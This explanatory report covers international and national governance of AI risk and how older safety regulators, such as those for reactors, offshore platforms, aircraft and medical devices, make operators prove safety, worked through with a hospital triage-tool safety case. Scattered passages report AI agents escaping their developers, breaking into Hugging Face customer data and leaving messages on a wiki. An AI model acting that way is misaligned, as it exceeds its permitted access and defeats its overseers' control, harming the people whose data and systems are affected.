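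The full Convention would apply to a public hospital's use of the triage tool. A private hospital using the same tool might instead be subject to whatever measures the government considered appropriate, unless it was treating patients on the state's behalf. This flexibility helped bring in countries that would not have accepted detailed duties for companies, but it leaves people harmed by companies with less certain protection. It also makes the Convention's effect on private AI developers hard to predict until states have made their declarations.

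Article 3 also lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided that they respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. National defence is outside the Convention altogether. The Convention also doesn't cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is wider than the AI Act's exception for real-world testing. The Hugging Face break-in might fall within the Convention's exception, because the agents got into customer data and so may have interfered with people's privacy.

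The Convention's oversight is weak. It creates no court and no fines, and it does not let individuals complain to an international body. Each state must designate an independent domestic body to supervise compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. States are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

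European patients already have a stronger treaty in one respect. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and people can sue their governments under it at a court in Strasbourg whose judgments are binding. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), a case about a man who died after treatment in several hospitals, the court held that states must make and enforce rules requiring public and private hospitals to protect patients' lives. It accepted that Portugal had such rules but found that the country's legal system had not dealt properly with the death. A government that let hospitals use triage software without any safety rules could be vulnerable to a similar claim, even without a treaty on AI.

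### What the AI Act already fulfils

When the EU ratified the Framework Convention, it declared that it would apply the Convention's obligations to companies through the AI Act, with other EU laws possibly contributing. On paper, the Act covers most of what Article 16 requires. Its risk management, testing, documentation and monitoring duties correspond closely to the Convention's list, and its bans on certain practices address the question of moratoriums. European companies will probably notice no new duties when the Convention takes effect.

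The Act and the Convention fit less well on timing. If the Convention enters into force in the spring of 2027, the EU will have promised to manage AI risks through duties for high-risk systems that start that December at the earliest. The Act also exempts many older systems, but the Convention does not. The EU could reply that the Convention allows measures in proportion to the risk, and that data protection and product safety law fill some of the gap. This defence is reasonable for a short delay, but weaker for a dangerous triage tool that stays exempt for years.

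The declaration is also narrower than the Convention. It refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, whereas the Convention covers activities throughout a system's life. A developer that tests a model and never releases it may therefore fall outside the declaration.

### What states owe without a treaty on AI

States also have duties under customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider themselves bound. One is to prevent activities on their own territory from seriously harming other countries. This is a duty of due diligence, so the state must make serious efforts to prevent the harm but does not guarantee success.

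The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, explained what due diligence requires of states in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010. Argentina had sued Uruguay over a Finnish-owned pulp mill on the river between them. The Court held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor private operators as well as public ones. A state must also assess the environmental effects of an industrial project that may seriously harm a neighbour. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly. But Argentina had not shown that the mill's discharges broke Uruguay's duty to prevent pollution, so the mill stayed open.

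In a 2011 advisory opinion, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what a state owes when it sponsors a company to explore or mine the deep seabed. The chamber advised that the state must have adequate laws and enforce them, and that a contract with the company is not enough. If the state does this, it is not liable merely because the company causes damage. The care required rises with the risk and can change as scientific knowledge improves. The chamber also said that developing countries generally owe the same care as rich ones, because otherwise companies could choose the sponsor with the weakest rules.

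In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ applied the duty to climate change. The court described the required care as stringent and said that a country may break international law by failing to regulate private emitters. The opinion is not binding, but courts and governments give such opinions considerable weight.

On this reasoning, a state where a frontier developer operates might already have to regulate the company, monitor what it does and require an assessment of risks to people abroad. Since July 2026, governments cannot easily claim that an escape by AI agents is unforeseeable. Agents from American companies have also affected systems in Europe, according to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The United States relies heavily on a voluntary accord with no penalties, and *Pulp Mills* suggests that due diligence requires more. American officials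 could answer that California's statute and the federal government's influence over releases also count towards due diligence.

There are serious objections. *Pulp Mills* and the later opinions concern the environment, and the 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm by the UN's International Law Commission cover only harm with physical consequences. States disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. The Netherlands considers it one, while Britain has said that there is not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule. The harm must also be significant, and messages left by agents on a German wiki would be very unlikely to qualify.

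It is also unclear how much a state has to know. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. No American official knew about OpenAI's escaped agents in June. But *Pulp Mills* requires a state to monitor dangerous activities, so a government may not be excused for not knowing what better monitoring would have revealed. Scientists have also had decades to establish how emissions affect the climate, while specialists still disagree about which safeguards a careful AI developer would use.

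States probably owe some care to prevent AI systems developed on their territory from causing severe physical harm abroad, for instance by shutting down a hospital's power supply. The argument for this duty is much weaker for stolen data. It hardly applies to a triage tool in a French hospital, even if an American company built it, because France controls what its hospitals use. A victim would also struggle to enforce the duty, because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The duty binds only states, so it reaches a developer only if the government passes a law.

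### The proposals of late 2026

Several governments now want something more specific, but nothing they have agreed so far would bind a state or a company.

Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, so the companies made their commitments directly rather than through a state. The Call is not legally binding. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

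The United States and China have discussed AI at two summits. After the September summit, Axios reported a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. A spoken promise can bind a state under international law if the state clearly meant it to, but nothing published about these talks shows such an intention. An incident channel could still be valuable, because without one each government would depend on intelligence or the press to learn of an accident in the other's laboratories.

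Canada is promoting a Technology Stability Board, which does not exist yet. The Canadian Press reported in September that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had raised the idea of such an organisation with foreign counterparts (*Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). That week Canada and 19 other countries called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it. On 3 December Solomon called the need for a board urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

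The proposed name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board's charter creates no legal obligations, but its standards have reached banks because governments wrote them into national law. After the financial crisis, it set a minimum for the funds that the largest banks must have available to absorb losses, and the EU made this binding on its own banks in 2019. A technology board could work the same way, and governments could set it up much faster than they could ratify a treaty. It would depend on its members' willingness to legislate, which is currently most doubtful in the country with the leading developers.

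The UN Secretary-General's proposal could lead to binding law, depending on its form. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that on 23 November António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. If the General Assembly adopts the framework as a resolution, it will generally be a recommendation. A treaty would bind the states that ratify it, and could require them to license developers or admit inspectors. The EU is also pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that the American midterm elections have made agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But states may be slow to ratify a treaty they have signed. By October 2026, the Framework Convention had been open for more than two years, and 20 of its 21 signatories had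 still not ratified it.

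## How do nuclear, offshore, aviation and medical regulators make operators show that a system is safe?

Unlike most developers of frontier models, a company that wants to run a reactor, pump oil from the North Sea or sell an airliner must first satisfy a safety regulator. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with four older industries, including nuclear power and aviation. It finds that government agencies in those industries commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough.

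Nuclear, offshore, aviation and medical regulators use different methods to make operators show that a system is safe. Five questions help to compare them: who holds the duty, what must that party show before operation, what must it report and review afterwards, who checks, and who can stop the system?

### Nuclear power in Britain

Nobody may install or operate a reactor in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The company that runs the site holds the licence and cannot transfer it, so the duty stays with the operator even if another company designed the reactor. Every licence carries the 36 standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Many of them require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for something, such as training or maintenance. ONR can demand to approve these arrangements, and once it has approved them, the company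 cannot alter them without ONR's agreement.

Condition 14 requires safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning. Under Condition 23, the operator must use the safety case to work out the limits within which the plant is safe, such as a maximum temperature, and keep to them at all times. British reactors therefore have many detailed numerical rules, but the operator derives and defends them. ONR's inspectors judge the result against general principles. An operator cannot use these as a checklist, because ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* states that they are not sufficient on their own as design standards.

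A company that holds the licence still needs ONR's permission to start a reactor. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that ONR can grant the licence long before construction, once it is satisfied with the site and the organisation. ONR then sets "hold points", stages that the company may not pass without permission. They typically include pouring the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to safety, bringing nuclear fuel onto the site, and starting the first chain reaction. For each hold point, the company submits a safety case covering the next step.

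Condition 22 controls any "modification or experiment" on an existing plant. The company must classify each change by its importance for safety and document why it is safe, and ONR can require its consent before the work starts. Tests can be more dangerous than normal running. The Chernobyl reactor, for example, exploded during a test in 1986. A similar condition for AI would have made OpenAI justify its hacking tests in advance, whether or not the model was on sale. Condition 36 applies the same approach to staffing, so a company must explain why the plant will still be safe before it shrinks its maintenance team.

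While the plant runs, the operator must report and investigate incidents and periodically reassess the whole safety case, usually every ten years. It must also refer certain safety questions to a committee of at least seven people, which cannot meet without a member who is independent of the operation. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) why.

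ONR assigns inspectors to each site and charges licence holders for its work. Under Condition 31 it can direct a company to shut down any plant or process, and the company then needs ONR's consent to restart. ONR can order a shutdown without first persuading a court, which the American government would have to do under Anthropic's leaked bill. Some of this may change, because the British government is considering a regulatory task force's recommendations from November 2025.

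### The American licence and the arithmetic of risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also licenses the operator, but its traditional rules, Parts 50 and 52, set more of the requirements in advance. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as prescriptive and based on light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Under one rule, as it stood in spring 2026, the applicant must show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a cooling pipe broke. A British operator would instead propose its own limit and argue for it.

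A fixed number is easy to check and gives the company certainty, but this one only makes sense for a water-cooled reactor with metal-clad fuel. It can't be applied to a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, because that fuel has no metal tubes to keep cool. The American and British approaches still differ only in degree, since American applicants also submit a long safety analysis of their particular plant.

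Over the decades the NRC has added a second method, probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a serious accident is. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years. On one such occasion in 1,000, both backup generators fail. In one in ten of those cases, staff do not restore power before the fuel overheats. The chance of damage to the reactor core by this route is then

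1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 per year.

Analysts repeat this for every sequence of failures they can identify and add up the results. The NRC has long used a total of one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark.

Estimating the probabilities is the hard part. If each generator fails one time in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together only one time in 10,000. But if both draw on the same tank, contaminated fuel disables both. The example's figure of one in 1,000 includes an allowance for such shared causes, which rests partly on judgement. The total also leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of.

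Under the traditional rules, an operator must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and send a written report on a wider range of events within 60 days. It may modify the plant without permission if the change does not alter the licence's technical specifications or increase risk more than minimally. NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant, and the agency can order a shutdown. A licence lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed, but unlike Britain's regulator, the NRC does not require a full reassessment every ten years.

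The United States has begun to move towards goal-setting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). The agency wrote them in response to a 2019 law that required it to accommodate other reactor types. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) calls them far more flexible than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* says that Part 53 uses probabilistic risk assessment to evaluate designs. The older rules are changing too. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says that an executive order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

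### Why Britain replaced its detailed offshore rules

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. By the evening of 6 July 1988, workers had shut one down for maintenance, removed a safety valve from its pipework and covered the opening with a plate that was not leak-tight. When the other pump stopped, the night shift tried to restart the first, unaware that the valve was missing. Condensate escaped and exploded. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reached this explanation even though most of the equipment lay on the seabed and key witnesses had died.

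The platform's "permit to work" system was meant to prevent such a mistake. Maintenance crews needed a written permit, so that one team's work would not endanger another's. But the day shift had not passed on the information about the valve, and Cullen found that this was not an isolated lapse (Vielvoye, 1990). The operator, Occidental, had treated the absence of reported problems as a sign that the system worked. But the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the system had already failed in an accident for which a court had fined the company (Hansard, 1990).

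The first explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. The company had switched the fire pumps to manual, as it did whenever divers were in the water, and scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads anyway. Many men waited in the accommodation block, and nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. The disaster killed 167 people. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped into the sea.

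Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors had checked a sample of the equipment and missed obvious defects, and Cullen doubted that this kind of inspection could ever show whether a company was managing safety well.

He also wrote that many regulations imposed solutions instead of objectives, and that technology had overtaken them. Official guidance discouraged alternatives that might have been safer. He saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of safety in a wider sense. He therefore recommended that each operator submit a safety case, that most new regulations set goals, and that the regulator check each operator's own audits of its management. He wanted to keep detailed rules in some areas.

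Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it may seem, because hardly anyone was enforcing them. A missing safety valve is dangerous under any style of regulation if nobody checks for it. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, told Parliament that the Department of Energy had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, but Cullen also blamed persistent understaffing.

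The government accepted all 106 recommendations, moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and paid for many more staff. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, reported that the budget would rise from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95 and his division planned to grow from about 100 people to 400. Because the regulator expanded at the same time as it adopted Cullen's new approach, it is hard to credit either change alone for what happened afterwards.

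### What an offshore operator has to do now

The first offshore safety case regulations date from 1992. The current ones date from July 2015 and followed an EU directive that responded to the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico (HSE, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015*, 2015).

The operator of a new production platform must consult the regulator early about the design, then submit its safety case at least six months before it starts work. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures, and that its management system is adequate. The platform may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case. For mobile drilling rigs, the owner holds the duty and the minimum period is three months.

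Requiring HSE to accept each offshore safety case was controversial in 1992, because operators of dangerous chemical plants on land only had to send in a report. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, answered that it would be inconsistent to demand proof of safety and then decline to judge it. But he insisted that the operator remained responsible for safety, since only the operator could manage it from day to day. He thought writing the case would help managers understand the risks of their own platform.

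An independent verifier also examines the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents, such as emergency shutdown valves. The operator must involve the verifier before completing the design and must record any reservations the verifier expresses. The checks continue for the life of the installation. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest, although the rules require independence and the regulator can see the records. A separate examiner reviews the design and condition of each well.

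Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the operator commits an offence if it does not follow the safety procedures in it. The operator has a defence if following them would have been dangerous and there was no time to revise the case. An offshore operator must send any material change to the regulator, normally three months in advance, and the change has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a large developer can weaken its framework and explain afterwards.

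Operators must report a major accident, or an immediate risk of one, without delay. They must also review the whole safety case at least every five years. The regulator, HSE, explains in *Thorough Reviews* that the purpose is to give confidence that the case is still "fundamentally sound", and suggests including people who do not run the installation. Revising one part of the case does not restart the five-year period, because HSE assesses only the part that changed. The operator sends HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing the review. HSE can also demand an early review, for instance if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches conditions on the installation.

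The regulator can prohibit operation if it finds the safety measures insufficient. It can also suspend an accepted safety case if the operator fails to revise it satisfactorily, and work on the installation must then stop.

### Aircraft: approving the design, then watching the fleet

In aviation, the main duty before operation falls on the manufacturer. It needs a type certificate, which approves the design, from an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the authority first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design complies. The manufacturer then carries out analyses, ground tests and flight tests. FAA staff review some of this evidence and delegate much of the rest to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who work under FAA supervision. The manufacturer needs further approval to produce the aircraft, and each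 aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The airline also needs a certificate and is responsible for maintenance and crew training.

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software on its own (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the same code may be harmless in one setting and lethal in another.

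American and European rules for large aircraft require that any failure which would destroy the aircraft or kill most of those on board be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single fault. Regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. They arrived at this number by working backwards:

- Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
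- Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours.
- Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a hundredth of that allowance: one per billion hours.

The target is strict but still allows some risk. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 90 million hours in 30 years. Any one type of catastrophic failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 types were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine such accidents.

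No company can test for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers measure how often components fail and calculate the chance that several independent ones will fail together. This does not work for software, which doesn't wear out. A mistake in the software is in every copy, so adding a second identical computer does not protect against it.

Regulators therefore look at how carefully the company developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. The FAA accepts it as one way to comply but does not strictly require it. The standard assigns software to a level according to the worst failure it could contribute to:

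| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At Level A the company must trace every requirement through to code and tests, and someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that it allows reverse thrust when both conditions are met and blocks it when either one is not. This gives good evidence that the software does what its requirements specify, but the wider safety assessment of the aircraft has to cover whether those requirements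 are the right ones.

After certification, American manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures and defects within 24 hours of finding that they occurred. Airlines must report mechanical problems, generally within four days, and accidents immediately. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying them. Major design changes need a new approval.

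Regulators can use a directive to get unsafe software fixed quickly. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to fix or replace the affected computers before further normal flights. Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, and most needed only to return to an earlier software version. Regulators could act this quickly because they knew which version each aircraft had and could forbid airlines to fly the affected ones.

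### Medical devices: three routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also places the main duty on the manufacturer. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the evidence it requires depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already for sale.

- Most Class II devices, those of moderate risk, go through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.
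- If a low- or moderate-risk device has no such predecessor, the manufacturer can make a "De Novo" request. The FDA then decides whether general rules and specific controls are enough to make that type of device reasonably safe and effective.
- Class III devices, such as implanted defibrillators, generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

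Most AI devices have used the 510(k) route. It is quicker, but reviewers focus more on how a product compares with an older one than on how safe it is in absolute terms. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale.

American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device, if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. A nurse ranking patients in a crowded waiting room may not have time to do this. If the FDA treated the hospital's triage tool as a device, it would probably be Class II, and its provider would use the 510(k) or De Novo route.

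Manufacturers must keep a quality management system, which FDA inspectors can examine. They generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. They have only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report such a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer.

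If the man with the failing heart died in an American hospital, and its staff linked his death to the tool on 10 March 2028, the hospital would have until 24 March to report it. If the provider first heard about it on 24 March, its own report would be due by 23 April. The European rules for medical devices would give the provider only 10 days.

Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily. A software patch that corrects a dangerous fault can count as a recall even if nothing is returned, and the company must report it within ten working days if its purpose is to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device and to tell hospitals to stop using it if there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm.

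### How an AI device can change without a new application

These procedures assume that a product stays much the same after approval. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application, but the provider of an AI system may want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but the FDA has explained in more detail what a plan should contain.

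Under FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The device must keep its intended use.

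Suppose the FDA has authorised the triage tool with a plan that lets the provider retrain it twice a year on data from customer hospitals. The tool will still use nurses' notes and vital signs, rank only adults, and leave the final decision to a nurse. The protocol defines a "miss" as an urgent patient whom the tool puts in the bottom half of the queue. A new version must not miss more urgent patients overall than the old one, and its miss rate must not rise by more than one percentage point in any age group.

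The provider retrains the tool and tests both versions on 2,000 urgent patients whose records it did not use in training. The old version misses 60 of them (3%) and the new one misses 44 (2.2%). But among the 400 patients over 80, misses rise from 12 (3%) to 18 (4.5%). The 1.5-point increase exceeds the limit, so the provider can't release the update, even though it misses fewer patients overall.

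The provider finds that its new training data contained few very old patients, so it adds more and retrains the tool. It then has to test on new patients, because repeated tests on the same ones would let it adjust the tool until it happened to pass. This time the old version misses 58 of 2,000 and the new one 46. Among those over 80, the old version misses 13 of 400 and the new one 12, so the update passes. The provider installs it at three hospitals for two weeks, as the protocol requires, and then at the rest. It tells users what has changed and keeps the test records for FDA inspectors, but it does not need to file a new application.

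Such a plan can go wrong if it tests too few patients. Six extra misses among 400 patients could easily be due to chance, and the second test could just as easily fail to detect a real deterioration of the same size. A protocol with ten times as many elderly patients would be much more reliable, but slower and more expensive. The FDA has to decide how many patients are enough when it reviews the plan, because it will not review each update.

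If the provider later wants the tool to rank children or suggest diagnoses, it will need a new application, because the plan covers neither change. Replacing the underlying model with another company's general-purpose model would also be hard to include in such a plan. The FDA expects changes to be specific enough to verify, and a new model could change the tool's behaviour in ways the old tests were not designed to detect.

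### The regimes compared

The nuclear and offshore regimes put the main duty on the operator, while aviation and medical device laws put most of it on the manufacturer. Each reactor or platform is largely unique, so its operator has to re-examine it at intervals because there are few similar installations whose failures could reveal its faults. A manufacturer may sell thousands of identical products, so regulators can learn from failures in any of them, and neither the FAA nor the FDA generally requires a periodic review of the entire safety argument. AI providers also sell many copies of one system, but each hospital may use its copy differently, which is a reason to want both periodic reviews of each installation and failure data from all copies.

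| Regime | Who holds the main duty? | What must they show before operation? | What must they report and review? | Who checks? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear | The site operator | A safety case for each stage, from construction to start-up | Incidents; the whole safety case, usually every ten years | ONR, with advice from the operator's safety committee | ONR, by direction |
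| American nuclear (traditional rules, spring 2026) | The plant operator | Compliance with detailed technical rules, and a safety analysis | Emergencies within an hour; other events within 60 days | The NRC, with inspectors at each plant | The NRC, by order |
| British offshore | The platform operator or rig owner | A safety case that the regulator accepts | Major accidents without delay; the whole safety case every five years | The regulator, and an independent verifier for critical equipment | The regulator, by prohibiting operation or suspending the safety case |
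| American aviation | The manufacturer for the design; the airline for operation and maintenance | Compliance with design rules, including about one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours | Manufacturers: certain failures within 24 hours; airlines: accidents immediately, mechanical problems within about four days | The FAA, and manufacturers' staff acting for it | The FAA, by airworthiness directive or emergency order |
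| American medical devices | The manufacturer | Equivalence to an existing device, or reasonable safety and effectiveness | Deaths and serious injuries within 30 days, or five working days if urgent | The FDA | The FDA, by ordering a halt to distribution and use, or a recall |

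## How is a safety case built, and how safe is safe enough?

Operators of British reactors and offshore platforms must write a safety case, and makers of self-driving cars would have to under the draft UN regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Reviewers must decide whether a safety case's argument holds and whether the level of safety it argues for is high enough.

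### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim about a particular system. For a hospital triage tool, the claim has to specify the software version, the patients, the hospital and the amount of risk. "The triage tool is safe" is too vague, because the tool may work well for adults in a quiet rural hospital and badly for children in a crowded city one.

The author then divides the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keeps dividing until evidence such as test results or records from use can support each one directly. For each claim divided this way, the author gives an argument for why it must be true if its sub-claims are. The author also lists assumptions, which are statements the case relies on without proof.

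Safety cases can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published safety case for AI because it puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Even if a model fails a hundred hacking tests, someone still has to argue that those tests resemble what a real attacker would need.

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard. They differ mainly in their names and shapes:

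| Part of the case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to support | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) |
| The reasoning that joins statements | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded rectangle) |
| Test results and other support | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) |
| The use and setting | Context (rounded rectangle) | Usually in the wording of the claim |
| Something the author takes for granted | Assumption (ellipse marked "A") | A claim marked as an assumption |

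### A small case for the triage tool

Take the updated triage tool, which put 46 of 2,000 urgent adults in the bottom half of the queue in its last test. Such a miss does little harm if a nurse quickly moves the patient up. The provider's safety case might look like this in CAE form:

- Top claim: In this hospital's emergency department, with a trained nurse on duty, the tool leaves no more than 1 urgent adult in 200 in the bottom half of the queue.
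  - Argument: An urgent adult stays there only if the tool misses the patient and the nurse does not correct the ranking. Multiplying the two rates gives 3% × 1/6 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200.
    - Claim A: The tool misses at most 3% of urgent adults.
      - Evidence: It missed 46 of 2,000 (2.3%) in the test. The higher figure allows for chance.
    - Claim B: Nurses correct at least five in six misses.
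      - Evidence: In a trial, nurses corrected 92 of 100 misses.
    - Assumption: Patients at this hospital resemble those in the test.

A reviewer now looks for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false. For example, another hospital may have found that the tool misses 6% of urgent adults.
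- An undermining defeater questions the evidence. The test records may have labelled some urgent patients as non-urgent.
- An undercutting defeater finds a gap in the reasoning, so the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

The reviewer raises an undercutting defeater against Claim B: the nurses in the trial worked in a quiet room and knew they were being watched, while a nurse on a crowded night may accept the ranking without checking it. The provider examines records of crowded shifts at hospitals that already use the tool and finds that nurses corrected only 40 of 100 misses, so Claim B fails. On such nights the tool would leave 3% × 60% = 1.8% of urgent adults in the bottom half of the queue. This is more than three times the limit, so the top claim fails too.

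The provider adds a fixed rule rather than relying on better training for the nurses. The rule sends a patient to the top of the queue if their pulse, blood pressure, breathing or oxygen level is outside set limits, however the AI ranked them. Bloomfield and Rushby call a component like this a "guard". They recommend guards for AI because engineers can check a simple rule far more thoroughly than a model that has learned from data.

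The provider tests the rule on the records of 200 urgent adults whom the tool had missed, and the rule catches 180. The new Claim B is that the rule catches at least five in six misses. The expected rate is now 3% × 10% = 0.3%, and even if the rule's true failure rate is 15%, the result is 0.45%, still within the limit. The calculation leaves out any misses the nurses might catch, because they look at the same vital signs as the rule and may overlook the same patients.

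The repair creates new doubts. If the rule sends too many people with minor problems to the top of the queue, urgent patients will wait behind them, so the provider needs another sub-claim, about false alarms. The rule will also miss a man whose heart is failing while his vital signs are still normal. The provider records this as a residual risk because it cannot eliminate it, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept it.

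### How much confidence does a case deserve?

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a method meant to counter this by making authors search for defeaters and build opposing cases. A case is unfinished until its author has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

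The method also limits arguments to five kinds of step. An author can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with a related one, split it into parts, calculate it from other figures, or attach evidence to it. Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that the claim above must be true if everything below it is true. A "side-claim" states the condition that makes the deduction valid. In the triage case, the side-claim is that an uncorrected miss is the only way the tool can leave an urgent patient in the bottom half of the queue. Writing this down exposes another gap, since the software might also crash and lose a patient's place.

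Assurance 2.0 separates what a test measured from what the author wants to conclude from it. The trial measured that nurses corrected 92 of 100 misses in a quiet room. The author wanted to conclude that nurses correct at least five in six at work. One way to judge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

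log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose such a good trial result had a 90% chance of occurring if Claim B was true and a 60% chance if it was false, because almost any nurse does well in a quiet room. The ratio of these chances is 1.5, so someone who was 50% confident in the claim should become only 60% confident. An equally good result on crowded shifts might have a 90% chance if the claim was true but only a 5% chance if it was false. The ratio would then be 18, and confidence would rise from 50% to about 95%. Analysts can combine independent pieces of evidence by adding the logarithms of their ratios.

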